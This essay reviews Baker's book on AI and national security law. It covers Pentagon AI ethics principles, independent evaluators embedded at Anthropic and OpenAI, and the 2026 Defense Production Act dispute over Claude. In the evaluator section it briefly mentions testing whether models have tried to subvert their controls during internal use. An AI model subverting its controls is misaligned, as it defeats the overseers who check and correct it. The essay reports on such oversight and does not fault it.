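In February 2020, the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, which must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). Baker treats the principles as a good start but adds that officials should not approve an application until they have worked out what the principles mean for it.

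In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department is now called, issued a strategy memo that neither mentions nor rescinds the five principles. A section on "responsible AI" calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". It tells officials to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and to put "any lawful use" language in AI contracts within 180 days. All existing AI guidance must conform to the memo, which also says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

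According to Defense One (2026), the strategy treats responsible AI and ethics as "blockers" to eliminate. This slightly overstates the text, which applies the word to obstacles such as slow testing, contracting and data sharing, and to other policies that delay experiments. The principles still formally apply. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 study by the congressional watchdog GAO, found the responsible-AI office short of staff but still describes responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the principles.

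Officials say the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The AI office that oversees the principles has also moved down the hierarchy. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary but has been under an undersecretary since August 2025, according to GAO.

The word "equitable" shows why Baker wanted indicative actions. The department's 2020 definition requires deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias, while the 2026 memo bans "ideological tuning" and says that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department. An official could defend balanced training data for facial recognition as a matter of accuracy, or reject it as ideology. If the department had adopted Baker's example as an indicative action in 2020, officials would have had to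 repeal a specific rule to abandon the practice, whereas now they can simply reinterpret "equitable".

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

The leading AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders inspect their safety work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR has six evaluators at Anthropic and that the company cannot veto what they publish.

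Anthropic can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

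The terms at OpenAI are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week pilot does not amount to such access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish the results for that model. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

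Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the publication terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

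A critic in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), adding that there was no settled way to fund the work.

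Another agreement covers more companies but specifies less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January.

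These arrangements do the most to address Baker's complaint that codes are too general. Apollo will test specific claims, such as whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use. Evidence could disprove such a claim, but it is hard to prove that an engineer failed to "strive".

They do much less about enforcement. The White House accord behind the December deadlines is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The evaluators have some firm rights under their agreements, including the right to say when redactions have affected their conclusions, but the companies signed voluntarily and could decline to renew. Unlike a university review board, Transluce has no power under its published terms to stop a project.

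The problem of the lowest common denominator also remains, because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who sees far less than METR does, unless the January standards set a higher minimum. Outside evaluators bring in views from beyond the company, but most are AI specialists, so they only partly answer Baker's objection about hearing from a single profession. The published terms give consumers no role and OpenAI employees a limited one.

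The evaluators' published plans cover the companies' models and safeguards, but not how the armed forces use them. An auditor could approve a model's safety tests without learning that a military customer gave its operators only seconds to check each target.

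## Reviews of the book and the test of its main statute, 2021 to 2026

Government lawyers reviewed the book warmly, but they had no real dispute to check Baker's reading of the law against. The Pentagon created one in February 2026, when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The legal argument was largely about whether the government can require a company to supply something it does not make, a question Baker had raised nearly five years earlier.

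### Praise from the readers Baker had in mind

Gade, general counsel of the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave the book four out of four "trench coats" in the Cipher Brief, a national security news site. He admits that lawyers who write about AI usually deserve some skepticism, but he thinks Baker had studied the subject thoroughly. Gade mainly values the book's breadth. He writes that other essays fixate on one law or a few policy issues, while Baker applies the centaur idea beyond autonomous weapons, to national security and privacy generally. Gade would like more on treaties. He wants a close look at how the United States handled past talks on cluster munitions and explosive remnants of war, and he suggests the history of negotiations on anti-satellite weapons as another comparison.

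Bunnell, writing in Lawfare in June 2022, praised Baker's practical sense of how bureaucratic and political pressure can help or spoil a decision. The gaps he found were in American law rather than the book, because most of the relevant statutes and rulings predate modern AI. He worried that officials would have to make decisions about technologies they barely understand. By then, the war in Ukraine had produced examples too recent for Baker's book. Ukrainian officials, for instance, were reportedly using face recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers and notify their families.

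Litka, who teaches at the Army's Command and General Staff School, reviewed the book in July 2022 for the Air Force's JAG Reporter. In the same sentence, he calls it a must-read and describes it as "asking a lot more questions than it answers." The open questions are partly deliberate, because Baker set out to give generalists a starting point. Litka adds several questions for lawyers who deal with hiring, contracts and investigations. But a lawyer who has to tell a general within days whether an order is legal also needs answers, and government lawyers were later in roughly that position with the DPA.

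All three reviewers were serving or former government lawyers, the readers for whom Baker wrote. Their praise is good evidence that the book is useful in a government legal office, but weaker evidence that its legal arguments would withstand an opponent's challenge. The endorsements on the publisher's page come from a similar circle. Avril Haines had held Baker's old post as legal adviser to the National Security Council, and Jason Matheny was the founding director of CSET, which published Baker's later papers. The third endorser, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, had run the Pentagon's AI center.

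The New Books Network, which publishes interviews with authors, describes the book differently, as an argument "for AI regulation through legislation". This is too narrow, because Baker expresses doubts about statutes in his introduction and devotes a chapter to tools outside the law. He does want the government to act, but legislation is only one of the methods he considers. The description better fits his next work on the DPA, in which he asks Congress to rewrite a statute.

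### What the Defense Production Act allows

The book treats the Defense Production Act (DPA) as the government's broadest potential authority over private AI. Congress wrote the Act with steel and tanks in mind and has renewed it more than 50 times. Three of its seven original titles remain in force, and *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) explains what each could do for AI.

The first of Title I's two powers lets the government require a company to fill its order ahead of other customers' orders. The Pentagon does this about 300,000 times a year, using one rating for orders critical to national defense and a higher one for the most urgent. Suppose a cloud company has one free block of computing time and three customers waiting: a bank, an Army laboratory with a lower-rated order and a missile-warning program with a higher-rated one. The missile-warning program goes first, then the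 laboratory, then the bank.

The second power, allocation authority, lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Baker imagines a president using it in a crisis to share out computing power or electricity for server farms. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that there is no other way to meet the need.

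Title III provides money through loans, guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy. A single Dutch company makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the most advanced chips. The government could use Title III to help start an American competitor and guarantee to buy some of its machines. Baker also suggests promising to buy labeled data for an intelligence agency that wants to train its own software.

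Title VII lets the government survey industry, with subpoenas if necessary. Baker thinks officials could use this power to follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs, and that it might prove as important as Title I. The Commerce Department had not published a survey of American AI since 1994. Some politicians have long disliked the power. When President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he warned that in peacetime these surveys would intrude on people who own and work in private businesses.

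The same title covers the review of foreign investments and lets competing companies cooperate under government supervision without breaking antitrust law. Baker saw no apparent record of anyone using the cooperation provision before the pandemic, but he thought a breakthrough in AI might call for it. President Trump invoked the provision for munitions makers in June 2026. Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who said the provision would let the companies "essentially collude" to solve supply problems.

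Baker did not ask the government to use all these powers in 2021. He thought allocation might suit an emergency, such as a war or another country's decisive lead in AI. He wanted officials, companies and universities to argue about the Act's limits before such an emergency arose.

### The gaps Baker found

The first of the twelve problems Baker lists is whether a company must accept a new contract, especially for a product it doesn't ordinarily make. The Act lets the president give priority to "performance under contracts or orders", which suggests that a contract already exists. But the same sentence lets him "require acceptance and performance" by anyone he finds capable, which implies that he can impose a new one. Baker concludes that the text supports either reading.

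The regulations are ambiguous, since they generally require companies to accept rated orders but seem to exempt "an item not supplied" or "a service not performed". Two federal agencies took the broader view on their websites. During the pandemic, officials and companies worked around the problem case by case. General Motors and Ford, for instance, formed partnerships with firms that already knew how to make ventilators. Baker advises that if Congress wants companies to make new products on command, it should write that requirement clearly into the law.

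Four of the other gaps also matter for AI:

- The executive branch has hardly used allocation authority since the Korean War, so nobody knows what "conditions" a president can attach. Baker thinks the wording is so broad that presidents may hesitate to rely on it.
- The Act protects a company that breaks a commercial contract to obey a government order. On Baker's reading it does not protect the company from lawsuits over injuries that its product causes.
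- One of the regulations' definitions of a "person" includes universities and another does not, so a university might challenge an order to give priority to AI research.
- It is unclear whether an order under the Act can override health, safety or environmental rules.

Baker wanted Congress to fix these problems at the Act's next renewal, due in 2025. He predicted litigation, though he regarded it as "a poor substitute for purposeful policymaking".

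### From a reporting order to an ultimatum

The first major use of the Act to regulate AI was close to what Baker had suggested for Title VII. In October 2023, President Biden ordered AI companies to report on their training activities, safety test results and handling of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The order did not dictate what the companies built or sold. Republicans called it overreach, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

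The next attempt was much more forceful. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", which conflicted with the Pentagon's new "any lawful use" rule. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, reports that Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA if it refused.

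Each side had a serious argument. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. A supplier's restrictions can limit what the armed forces do once they have built a model into their planning, and a company's executives do not answer to voters. Anthropic was defending limits that the Pentagon had accepted when it signed the contract. A promise to stay within the law also means less where the law has few rules, and American policy does not ban autonomous weapons.

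### Claude without its contract limits

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates two demands that the government might have made. The milder one is that Anthropic supply the same model, with the same weights and abilities, but without the contractual bans. The government would argue that this changes only the terms of sale. On that view, Baker's question does not arise, because Anthropic already makes the product. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them.

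Everyday comparisons can support either side. If a truck maker's contracts forbid buyers to mount guns, an army that orders trucks without that clause is still ordering the same trucks. But if a security firm supplies guards on condition that they never make arrests, guards who do make arrests are arguably a different service, even if they are the same people. Anthropic's conduct is also ambiguous. It loosened its terms for national security customers, which showed that the terms could change while the model stayed the same, but it kept these two bans.

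The regulations help Anthropic at first, because a company can reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, and the government could also use its allocation authority, which has open-ended "conditions". Rozenshtein thinks this language arguably favors the government, though he agrees with another analyst, Charlie Bullock, that neither side has "a slam dunk".

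Rozenshtein quotes Baker three times, each time from the 2021 paper. He makes Baker's view sound a little firmer than it was when he writes that, as Baker notes, the Act's text does not go as far as forcing companies to make new products. Baker thought the text was ambiguous and wanted Congress to clarify it. This matters because a court that finds a statute ambiguous still has to choose a reading, and the government could cite the agencies that had read it more broadly.

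### A retrained Claude

The harsher demand would be for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safety restrictions from the model itself. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, so Baker's question applies directly. The government could argue that retraining is covered because the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. But the Supreme Court has grown skeptical of officials who claim vast powers from unclear wording, and it used that reasoning to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

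In 2021, Baker had suggested a precedent for such a fight in the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software that would unlock an iPhone. In a related case, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. Rozenshtein says the government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly empowers it to compel companies. Judges might still be reluctant to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product.

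Retraining would raise a free speech problem too. If a company expresses its values when it decides what its model will refuse to do, an order to remove those refusals might compel speech. The Supreme Court has protected some choices that platforms make with algorithms, but it has not decided whether that protection covers training an AI model. Baker had listed the First Amendment among the likely challenges to the Act.

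Baker's point about liability would also matter if Anthropic removed a safeguard under a government order and the retrained model then contributed to an operator mistaking a clinic for a barracks. The Act would protect Anthropic from claims by customers whose orders it had delayed, but on Baker's reading the victims' families could still try to sue the company.

Rozenshtein expected that if the government issued an order, Anthropic would comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and within days ask a court to block it. He also thought Hegseth might not need to win, since a credible threat could be enough. He quotes Baker's remark that "the availability of potential authority" can bring results without anyone invoking the law. Baker was writing about vaccines, for which the Biden administration consulted companies and worked out needs with them, whereas a three-day ultimatum uses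 the same leverage in a much less friendly way.

### The supply-chain label in two courts

Anthropic refused on 26 February despite the threat, and the Pentagon then moved to exclude Claude instead of compelling the company to supply it. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

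Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Rozenshtein had already found the label hard to reconcile with the DPA threat, which assumed that the country needed Claude so badly that the government had to compel access. The Pentagon could reply that it needed the technology but did not trust the company that controlled it. Central Command's use of Claude in the first strikes on Iran supports both points, since it shows how useful the model was to the military and how much a supplier might disrupt by changing it.

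Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal authorities. It won the first case in August, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). A federal judge in California found that the designation challenged there was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public criticism of the government's position in the contract talks, and concluded that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

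The Pentagon won the second case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Both rulings can stand because they deal with different designations, but the judges took very different views of the danger.

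On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. If the ruling stands, a supplier's insistence on limits could itself count as a security risk, while a reversal may make it harder for the Pentagon to exclude a supplier that it sincerely believes could interfere with its systems.

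The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive. No decision had been reported by early December. Neither lawsuit will resolve Baker's question, because the Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the DPA.

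### Temporary renewals

Congress has not settled the question either, though it has repeatedly renewed the DPA. The Act's main powers expired on 30 September 2025, and lawmakers revived them in November until 30 January 2026. In December they extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension came in a stopgap spending law, which GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* says was signed into law in early September. The text published by the Senate Appropriations Committee in August sets the new expiry date at 11 December 2026.

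The government has meanwhile kept using the Act. In October, the administration turned to it to raise gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries.

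A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 and restrict Title I. Under the bill, the president could give orders priority only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The new limit might have delayed Hegseth's threat, since the president would have needed an emergency, but presidents declare national emergencies themselves. The bill's changes to Title I, as the research service describes them, do not address whether a company must make a product it does not already sell.

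The powers to set priorities, allocate resources and survey industry will lapse if Congress does not renew them by 11 December. The rules on foreign investment and on voluntary agreements between companies have no expiry date.
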